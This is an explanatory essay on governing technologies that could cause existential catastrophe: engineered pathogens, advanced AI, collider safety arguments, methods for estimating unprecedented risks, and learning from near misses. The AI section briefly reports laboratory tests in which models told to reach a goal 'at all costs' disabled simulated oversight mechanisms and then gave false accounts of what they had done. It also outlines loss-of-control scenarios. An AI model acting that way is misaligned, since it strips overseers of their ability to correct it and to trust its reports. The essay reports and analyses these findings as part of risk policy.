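# Governing emerging technologies that could cause an existential catastrophe

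## What makes a technological risk unprecedented

Most new technologies have brought far more benefit than harm, and governments have usually regulated them by correcting faults after accidents exposed them. That method may not work for a few technologies, above all engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because the first serious accident or attack could kill a large part of humanity. Beckstead and Ord (2014) raised this problem with the British government in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter for the annual report of its Chief Scientific Adviser.

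Technology's record so far looks good. Over 150 years, average income in the United Kingdom rose more than sevenfold in real terms, and life expectancy doubled from about 40 to 80. Technology deserves much of the credit. These gains are already net of the harm it did, because factory accidents and faulty drugs also affect average income and life expectancy.

Statistics such as life expectancy reflect only harms that have happened. A technology that carried a one-in-ten chance of destroying civilisation, but happened not to, would look like a pure success in them. President Kennedy later put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", yet the crisis did not affect British life expectancy.

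An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity or wrecks the world economy for years, whether or not humanity recovers. A plague that killed a third of all people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if societies later rebuilt. A risk is unprecedented if its worst outcome has never occurred, so that no record of past cases shows how likely it is or how to prevent it. A risk can be severe without being unprecedented. Natural pandemics, for example, threaten global catastrophe but have plenty of precedents. A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, so simply banning a dangerous one is rarely an attractive option.

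### Engineered pathogens

Spanish flu and HIV each killed tens of millions of people, yet no disease has come close to killing everyone. Part of the reason lies in natural selection. A pathogen spreads through hosts who can pass it on, and a dead host usually can't. Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023), in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?*, set out the standard model, in which the number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect, in a population without immunity, is proportional to

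β / (γ + δ)

Here β is the rate of transmission, γ the rate of recovery, and δ the extra death rate from the disease. The fraction grows as δ falls, so biologists long expected diseases to evolve towards harmlessness. But the multiplication inside the body that harms a patient also makes the patient more infectious, so β tends to rise with δ. If each increase in deadliness brings a smaller gain in transmission than the last, the fraction peaks at an intermediate level of deadliness.

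An intermediate level of virulence can still be deadly. In a hypothetical case where β grows with the square root of δ and γ stays fixed, the peak falls at δ = γ, and a disease at that peak kills half of the people who catch it.

Some diseases also don't fit the model. Kun and colleagues point out that people can catch Ebola from corpses, that smallpox grew deadlier over the centuries, and that HIV became milder in Uganda but more virulent in the Netherlands and the United States. Even in the textbook case, the myxoma virus that Australians released to kill rabbits, very virulent strains kept circulating while the average death rate fell from close to 100 per cent. So selection makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that a disease will be both extremely lethal and extremely contagious.

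A pathogen's designer can ignore even this loose limit, because they need not care whether the organism thrives in the long run. In *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Beckstead, Ord and five co-authors worried that a single organism could combine high lethality, high infectiousness and a long incubation period. These traits occur separately in nature. Selection might weaken such a pathogen after its release, but only while it was infecting people.

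The best-known evidence that laboratory work can make a virus more dangerous came by accident. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations added a gene that regulates the immune response to mousepox, a relative of smallpox. The altered virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018, *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*). Beckstead and Ord put the death rate at 60 per cent, even among mice immune to the original virus, whereas according to *Dual-use decision making*, 60 per cent was the rate for genetically resistant mice, and every vaccinated mouse died. By 2003 another team had raised the death rate to 100 per cent and found treatments that protected the animals.

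Publication started a debate that has never fully ended. The Australian government thought it safer to publish, largely because another laboratory might otherwise make the same kind of change without foreseeing the result. Critics replied that a hint about how to defeat a smallpox vaccine could only endanger people. Others credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, since it suggested that a vaccine alone might not be enough. All of them were extrapolating from an experiment on a mouse virus in mice. Mousepox and smallpox are related, which is a good reason for concern, but the experiment did not show that the result would carry over to human disease.

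### Advanced AI

When Beckstead and Ord wrote, AI that could think and plan across all the domains that humans can existed only in "very primitive forms". They cited a 2012 survey that asked the 100 most-cited researchers in the field when machines would carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer among the 29 who replied was a 10 per cent chance by 2024 and 50 per cent by 2050. In late 2026, general-purpose AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. One main theme of the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) is AI's shift from answering questions to carrying out long tasks with software tools.

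People who fear a catastrophe from AI have at least three dangers in mind. One is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Humans could lose control of AI systems without anyone intending harm. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems to have the ability to undermine human oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. Laboratory tests provide some evidence on the first two conditions. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs"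 have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then given false accounts of what they did, although such an instruction encourages this behaviour. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for real loss of control.

Concentration of power differs from the other dangers because the AI works exactly as its owner wishes. The concern in the 2014 brief was that a single group or country with far better AI than anyone else could gain a decisive advantage, and that a strong enough lead in one area, such as strategy, hacking, technology research or economic output, might be sufficient. Remedies for one of these dangers may do nothing for another. A filter that blocks malicious customers does not limit the company or state that runs the system. An AI that obeyed its owner perfectly would solve the problem of control but make the owner's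 advantage more secure.

### Why ordinary regulation struggles

Beckstead and Ord give four reasons why such technologies are hard to regulate, the first of which is the size of the stakes. If a technology has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a billion people, its expected toll is a million deaths, which would justify strict rules for any ordinary product. They conclude that governments should seek a high degree of certainty that all reasonable precautions are in place, provided the danger has "a baseline of scientific plausibility". This condition matters because without it, anyone could obtain public money for an imaginary danger by claiming a large enough death toll.

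These technologies are also harder to control than nuclear weapons were. A nuclear bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, rare materials that governments can guard. Engineering a virus takes modest knowledge and equipment by comparison. In AI, the clearest example is the open-weight model, whose developer publishes the learned numbers that make it work. Bengio and colleagues observe that nobody can recall those numbers once people have downloaded them.

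A technology can also develop faster than governments can agree on how to control it. Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic weapons preceded the bombing of Hiroshima by six years, which is less time than many countries need to negotiate and ratify a treaty. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which they may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but may find the technology already in use if they wait for solid evidence.

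The remaining difficulty, which most clearly separates these risks from familiar ones, is that nobody can manage them by trial and error. One example is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. Spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere might cool the planet, but there is only one atmosphere to experiment on, and stopping the experiment could be the most dangerous part. Huw Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a case study that accompanies Beckstead and Ord's chapter, warn that a sudden halt to the spraying might bring on catastrophic warming.

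### Why politics undersupplies protection

Even a government that understood all this and wanted to act would have a weak incentive to do so, because protection from a global catastrophe is a public good, which benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing. If a safety programme costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world, a country that receives 5 per cent of the benefit would spend $10 billion to gain $5 billion. It therefore declines, as does every other country in the same position, although all of them would be better off sharing the cost. The Future of Humanity Institute stresses that even large countries capture only a small proportion of the value they create by providing such protection, and that for some threats a single country outside an agreement could undo the work of the rest.

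Parties find it even harder to share the cost of protection when they can't agree on what it is worth. In an ordinary market, a few speculators who take an unprecedented danger seriously can move prices by themselves. For a public good, the parties must agree on its value, and experts may give them little help. In 2009 about 20 leading AI researchers met to discuss the social effects of their field, and the group that considered its long-term future reported "overall skepticism" about large-scale loss of control. In the 2012 survey, by contrast, the median respondent gave an 8 per cent probability to an "extremely bad" outcome on the scale of an existential catastrophe. Beckstead and Ord distrusted both results. The panel had included no concerned outsiders and gave no reasons for its confidence, while the survey had few respondents, who were experts in building AI, not in forecasting its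 effects. Beckstead and Ord inferred only that the risk deserved investigation.

Lobbying further favors industry over the public. A company that sells synthetic DNA would bear the full cost of a rule requiring it to check every order, so it has good reason to hire lobbyists to oppose the rule. The millions of people the rule might save from an outbreak will never know it saved them, and they hire no lobbyists. The same imbalance weakens rules on many kinds of pollution. It is usually corrected when a disaster turns public opinion against the industry, but with a technology that could cause an existential catastrophe, that correction may come too late.

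Future generations cannot vote. The brief quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who estimated that extinction would prevent some 500 trillion lives, assuming a steady population of about five billion, lifetimes of 100 years and another ten million years of human history. Philosophers dispute how much weight merely possible people deserve, but the political problem also affects people already alive. A politician who faces an election within a few years has little to gain from a measure that would mainly benefit today's small children.

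### The case against the whole framing

Some researchers think that talk of existential risk, at least from AI, is speculation with undeserved political influence. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found that some authors define dangerous AI by its consciousness or sentience and assume that machines will attain these states. Others put figures on events that nobody has observed; one paper argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Almost none discussed the chips, data centres, investment and politics on which any future AI depends. Bareis and colleagues add that public attention is limited, so time spent on extinction draws attention away from present problems such as the market power of large technology companies or the use of AI in policing vulnerable groups.

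This criticism of that body of writing is hard to dismiss, but it does less to weaken the general worry. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024 and included only peer-reviewed work, though they acknowledge that the debate takes place largely in books and blogs. The complaint about consciousness also doesn't apply to Bengio and colleagues' account of lost control, because they define the relevant capabilities entirely by what a system observably does. On that account, the open questions are whether AI will become capable enough and whether monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Experts disagree widely about both.

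The charge that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms is easier to test. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about benefits. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that the catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but that bias and job losses still worried them much more. This counts against the idea that people can worry about only one kind of risk at a time. But the experiments measured what people thought after reading headlines, so they don't settle the complaint about regulation,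 which is that a parliament that debates extinction spends less time on problems such as biased hiring software.

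## Estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened

A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe needs some idea of how likely it is. It can estimate the risk of house fires by counting past ones, but an unprecedented catastrophe has no past cases. Researchers therefore use indirect evidence: how long humanity has survived, what is physically possible, how often smaller accidents happen, and what informed people expect. Estimates for the same danger can differ by a factor of millions.

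### Survival records

Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, and no natural disaster has wiped them out. Suppose that asteroids, volcanoes and all other natural hazards together had a 1-in-500 chance of causing extinction in any given century. The chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would then be

(1 − 1/500)^2000 ≈ 1.8%

Surviving that long would be very unlikely if the natural risk were 1 in 500 per century, so the risk is probably lower. Beckstead and Ord make this argument and then repeat it for *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species that lasted about 1.8 million years. At a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century, the chance of surviving 18,000 centuries is about 2.7 per cent. They give "less than 2%" for both probabilities, which is slightly too low for the second but doesn't affect their conclusion.

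*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have survived to bound the natural extinction rate more rigorously. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 87,000 per year, a species has about one chance in ten of lasting 200,000 years, roughly the age of *Homo sapiens*. At 1 in 14,000, it has about one chance in a million, so the paper treats that rate as an almost certain upper bound on the natural risk. Counting from the appearance of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the one-in-ten bound to 1 in 870,000 per year.

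These ceilings fit the extinction rates of other mammals and the frequency of most individual hazards. Asteroids at least five kilometres across, for instance, strike about once in six million years. Very large volcanic eruptions are more frequent, with one estimate of one every 17,000 years, but an eruption of that size need not threaten the whole species. After the most severe eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, people in South Africa seem to have lived much as before.

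This argument works only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, so it offers no reassurance about new technologies. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. If those weapons had carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction every year, humanity would still have had a 44 per cent chance of surviving this long, so its survival is only weak evidence against even an annual risk that high. For AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, the record covers a few years at most.

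Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human-made risks are much larger than natural risks. They take Kennedy's lower estimate of the chance of nuclear war in 1962, one in three, and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. The risk of extinction that year would then have been 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the risk from natural causes. But Kennedy's estimate was one man's impression and the one in a thousand is a supposition, so the comparison shows only that human-made risk could be very small and still exceed natural risk.

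### The anthropic shadow

Even for natural hazards, survival is hard to interpret as evidence about risk, because nobody can find their own species' extinction in the past, however common extinctions are. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical records therefore make the deadliest events look rarer than they are.

In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a planet has a 50 per cent chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and intelligent life has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Among a thousand such planets, about 500 have an eruption, and life survives on 50 of them. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption gives 550 with observers, of which only 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is one in two, 5.5 times higher. If eruptions were always fatal, no observers would find one in their planet's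 past, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should put no trust in estimates based on the historical record for events that would certainly kill everyone.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their ceilings against this worry by modelling the time a species needs to become capable of studying its own past. If this happens by chance at a constant rate, the correction is small, and even in the worst case the ceilings rise by less than a factor of two. In a very dangerous world, the few species that survived long enough to study fossils would mostly have reached that point quickly and would see a short history behind them, whereas humans see a long one. The record becomes uninformative only if a species must wait a nearly fixed time, close to 200,000 years, before it can do science. They find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more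 than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical estimate needed no correction. What people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that evidence is no weaker because they couldn't have had different evidence. Thomas accepts the figure of 5.5 but denies that it measures an error in the historical estimate. Given that life survived, people should expect to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and over a long record the two effects cancel.

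Suppose that geologists look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions, and that life survived both despite having only a one in a hundred chance of doing so. If the chance of an eruption is one in eleven per period, the probability of any particular sequence with two eruptions is (1/11)² × (10/11)²⁰, or about 0.0012. If the chance is one in two, it is (1/2)²², or about 0.00000024. The chance of survival multiplies both figures equally, so it does not affect their ratio. The record is about 5,000 times more probable if the chance of an eruption is one in eleven than if it is one in two, which agrees with the ordinary count of two eruptions in 22 periods.

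Thomas's argument depends on a disputed step in probability theory, about whether merely being one particular observer among many should change anyone's estimate of a physical chance. The dispute matters little for natural extinction, because Thomas would leave the upper bounds on its probability unchanged and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would change them only slightly.

### Physical calculations

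For some dangers, scientists can calculate whether the disaster is possible. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of an atomic bomb might set off nuclear fusion in the air and burn up the atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division.

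A nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere only if fusing nitrogen nuclei heated the air faster than fast-moving electrons radiated the heat away. Three Manhattan Project scientists wrote up the calculation in 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. According to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the energy losses always exceeded the gains, whatever the temperature. For quantities they didn't know, such as how readily nitrogen nuclei react, the three had picked the most dangerous value. They still asked for further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. A fuller calculation in 1979 confirmed that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way.

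In 1954, scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory behind the 1946 report, got a different calculation badly wrong. They expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of four to eight megatons of TNT, but it produced fifteen. Their model had left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout spread over parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the boat's crew. The physicists were experts in the subject and knew that a mistake could kill people.

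Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this kind of failure into a general point about safety reports. A report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion has really given the chance *if its argument is sound*. Writing X for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report might put the chance of disaster at about one in a billion, based on an argument that looks very solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. If there is a flaw, disaster might still be unlikely, again with a chance of one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk. This makes the total about a thousand times higher than the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report had put the risk at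 10 per cent, the same chance of a flaw would hardly have mattered. The correction is important only when the reported probability is tiny, and worth making only when the stakes are huge.

One in a thousand is, if anything, too low an estimate of the chance that a safety report's argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many errors never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors. Even a correct calculation can give the wrong answer if the theory behind it is wrong. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, far too low, because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the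 planet's interior.

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in the United States, some people feared that it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that would convert the planet into more of the same. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. One analysis used this to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. But the analysis had around 30 steps, and if each step had even a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3 per cent, over a million times the reported upper limit on the risk.

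Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued that the case for its safety was flawed. Observers will always find that their own planet has survived, so its survival alone could not show that the collider was safe. This is the anthropic shadow again, and Thomas rejects their correction for the same reason as before. Nearly two decades after they raised the problem, then, philosophers still disagreed about whether it was a flaw. Even if a safety argument is flawed, the danger may still be small. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate of the risk, below one in a trillion per year, was lower than the original.

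The safety review for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, where the main fear was of black holes, was stronger because it had backup arguments. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any black hole would evaporate almost at once. If that were wrong, other physics implied that a stable black hole would carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then already have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth, yet the Earth has survived. If that were wrong too, either black holes would grow too slowly to matter or they would long ago have destroyed dense stars that still exist. If three arguments each had a one in a hundred chance of failing, and failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Real arguments usually share some assumptions, so the gain is smaller.

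Their paper gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, and objects that the chance of an error in such a figure is far larger than the figure itself. Ord and colleagues worked out how confident a regulator would have to be. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, in a world of 6.5 billion people, the second term of the formula (the chance of a serious flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw) had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even with a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent. They saw no basis for assuming it was that low and asked for more analysis.

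The method's main weakness is that the most important number in the formula, the chance of disaster if the experts are wrong, is usually a guess. A critic might also object that, by the same reasoning, nobody should drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel. By contrast, physicists had proposed a mechanism by which strangelets and black holes could cause a disaster.

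### Accident rates

Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses have a record of small accidents, and a small accident could start a pandemic. Researchers can therefore estimate the chance of such a pandemic by multiplying the rate at which workers become infected by the share of those infections that would spread. This method was central to a dispute over experiments that made the H5N1 bird flu virus capable of spreading through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans.

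In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who thought the research too dangerous to continue, estimated its risk using American reports covering 2004 to 2010. Workers at high-containment laboratories had caught four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. Lipsitch, Inglesby and other critics put the chance that one such infection would spread widely at between 5 and 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a yearly chance of causing a pandemic of between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 800. The critics also assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 per cent of the world's seven billion people and kill 1 to 60 per cent of those infected, which gives a death toll between 17 million and 1.6 billion.

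Ron Fouchier, a virologist who ran such experiments at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, worked from the same American reports. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he calculated that an infection from his laboratory would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. His figure is about 40 million times lower than the critics', and specific assumptions account for the whole gap.

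| What Fouchier changed | Reduction in the estimate |
|---|---|
| Counted only viral infections, of which there were none, and only his laboratory's ten workers | about 14 times |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 times |
| Vaccination of staff against the virus | about 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 times |
| Infected workers give off less virus | 100 times |
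| Quarantine after any exposure | 100 times |
| The altered virus spreads less easily than pandemic flu | 2 times |

Fouchier took the figure for antiviral drugs from studies of patients and the one for vaccination from trials in healthy adults. Others of these reductions are his own judgement. He acknowledges that nobody has measured how much sealed cabinets and training help, and he chose a factor of ten as a cautious minimum.

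The absence of viral infections is weaker evidence than it looks. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, noted that if no infections occur in a given number of laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by that number. At that rate, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. For 2,044 laboratory-years, the rate is 0.15 per cent, only slightly below the 0.2 per cent they had started from. They added that viruses had infected people in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and that laboratories often fail to report infections.

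Fouchier also multiplied his safeguards' chances of failure together as if the failures would be independent, but both the drugs and the quarantine depend on someone noticing the exposure. He thought an exposure would be unlikely to go unnoticed, because staff and electronic systems monitor the equipment. If one in ten exposures did go unnoticed, and the rest of his calculation stayed the same, the overall risk would rise about fiftyfold.

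The formula for flawed arguments also applies here. If there is one chance in a hundred that Fouchier's reasoning contains a serious mistake, and the critics' lowest figure of 1 in 10,000 per year is correct in that case, the yearly risk is about one in a million, more than 30,000 times his highest figure. That is still a low risk for a single laboratory, and he reasonably objected to applying average accident rates to a facility with far more protection than average. The critics' figure makes more sense as a warning about what would happen if many ordinary laboratories took up the work.

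Fouchier also disputed the estimated death toll. The viruses had adapted to ferrets, and adapting a virus to one species often weakens it in others, which is how scientists made several vaccines. The 60 per cent death rate came from confirmed H5N1 cases, which leave out people who were never ill enough to see a doctor. These are reasonable objections to the top of the critics' range, but they do less to undermine the bottom, where a death rate of 1 per cent still means millions of deaths.

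### Expert forecasts

When there is no useful record and no calculation to check, the remaining option is to ask people who know the subject. In the 2012 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave an 8 per cent chance to an existential catastrophe, but a combined 60 per cent to good or extremely good outcomes. Beckstead and Ord were cautious about these figures because there were few replies and the respondents lacked expertise in forecasting. They also noted that predictions about AI have a mixed record, and that the answers express personal degrees of confidence, not measurements of an objective chance.

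Wording can shift the answers as well. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents were asked for the chance that the same outcome would happen because humans could not control AI systems, and their median was 10 per cent. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that contains it, so these estimates are rough.

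The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on surveys with its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament brought together 80 experts, most of them in fields such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons, and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting political and economic events over a few months or years. Participants spent months making forecasts, explaining them and trying to persuade one another.

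The experts and superforecasters mostly failed to agree. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20 and 9 per cent. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction caused by AI, at 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. Both groups thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe, which makes sense. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill almost everyone in every environment where people live and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves.

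The superforecasters' skill may not carry over to an event without precedent, because they built their track record on questions that resolved soon and often resembled earlier ones. The tournament also included some short-term questions, and the superforecasters did badly on those about AI. They expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. That is a reason to doubt that the superforecasters understood how fast AI was moving. It doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction, because someone can foresee rapid progress and still be wrong about its consequences.

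### What the numbers can support

These estimates are rough but good enough for some comparisons. Even the estimate from the superforecasters, the less worried group, is 1 per cent by 2100, or about 1 in 7,800 per year. That is nearly twice the near-certain upper bound on natural extinction risk and more than a hundred times the tighter bound of 1 in 870,000. A government dividing a budget between asteroid defence and human-made dangers therefore has reason to give more to human-made dangers, whichever group of forecasters is right.

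These estimates are much less useful for enforcing a fixed limit. A rule might permit an experiment only if its yearly chance of starting a pandemic is below one in a million. Fouchier's figures put his laboratory below that limit by a factor of more than 30,000, while the critics' figures put it above the limit by a factor of at least 100. An official who applied the rule would in effect be choosing whose assumptions to believe, and a laboratory that wants permission has a strong incentive to supply optimistic ones. The official would do better to ask which assumptions account for the gap and whether anyone can test them. For example, a laboratory could regularly test its staff's blood for antibodies to investigate how often exposures go unnoticed.

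A government also cannot avoid the problem by refusing to act on contested numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers routinely work with imprecise probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the choices. This is a good reason to use such estimates, but it doesn't settle how much weight they should carry against the known benefits of a technology. Regulators should be most suspicious of extremely small estimates. A developer who reports a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster has usually shown only that the known routes to disaster are closed, so a regulator should want independent arguments for safety before relying on anything close to that figure.

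## Learning about safety without a catastrophe to learn from

Fouchier and his critics could disagree by a factor of 40 million because neither side had ever seen the event whose probability they were estimating. In most industries, accidents eventually settle such arguments. Engineers build something they believe is safe, it fails, investigators find out why, and regulators write a rule to prevent the same failure.

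### How airlines learned from crashes

The Comet, the first jet airliner, went into service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, and engineers who did not yet know the cause made dozens of changes to cover every fault they could think of. Flights resumed in March, and sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

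British investigators then put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate climbing and landing. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split open from the corner of a window because the repeated pressure changes had weakened the metal. Regulators later required evidence that new airliners could withstand this kind of fatigue.

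Decades of such corrections have made flying very safe, though better engines and navigation also helped. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated that a passenger's chance of dying on a flight fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Most accidents kill nobody. IATA's director general put the rate of fatal ones at one per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, down from one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016 (Transportation Today, *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*, 2026).

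Learning from accidents works only if society survives them, there are enough flights to show whether a fix has worked, and investigators can find the cause. At a rate of one per 5.6 million flights, the world's airlines can expect about seven fatal accidents a year, so a regulator can tell within a few years whether the rate is falling. Slow investigations delay this learning, a concern IATA raised again in its latest safety review, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

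An existential catastrophe would meet none of these conditions. The cause may be hard to find even after a lesser disaster. Nearly seven years after COVID-19 appeared, governments still disagree about whether the virus reached people from an animal or from a laboratory, and the two explanations call for different rules. Regulators of these technologies therefore have to learn from smaller events than the one they fear, or from artificial ones.

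### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. People tend to find near misses reassuring, which makes them harder to learn from, even though they are much more common than disasters and do far less harm.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure or a near miss. The near-miss manager got about the same ratings as the successful one, and only the manager who failed was rated clearly lower. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who did not.

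That could be a sensible reaction, since every escape is some evidence, though weak, that the danger is small. If each near miss carried a 1-in-20 chance of disaster, an organisation would still get through ten without one about 60 per cent of the time. Dillon and Tinsley also concluded that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, which is hard to explain as careful reasoning from evidence.

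NASA made this mistake with the space shuttle. Insulating foam broke off the fuel tank on most launches that cameras recorded clearly. Because the shuttles returned safely, managers came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. In January 2003, a piece struck *Columbia*'s wing, and the shuttle broke apart on its return, killing seven astronauts.

How people describe a near miss seems to affect how cautious they are afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested this with decisions about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for specialists in workplace health, summarises the same research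 less hopefully. According to that summary, stressing the role of luck removes the false reassurance a near miss gives, but leaves people no more careful than if they had never heard of it.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found that American airlines between 1990 and 2007 improved after accidents, including other companies' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without clear signs of serious danger. In *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (The Daily Universe, 2016), Madsen said that airlines still pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does. Makers of newer technologies will therefore probably learn less from their own near misses.

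Even an alarming near miss can leave much unknown, as nuclear false alarms show. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the alarm was false.

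Engineers learned something useful from each of these faults. The Americans, for example, built a separate site for testing software to keep exercises out of the live system. But nobody learned how close the world had come to war, because each alarm ended before a leader had to decide whether to retaliate. Petrov's decision supports the view that human judgement protects people from faulty machines, and also the view that survival depended on who happened to be on duty. Officials who want to leave the system alone will prefer the first view because it is more comforting.

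### Laboratory escapes

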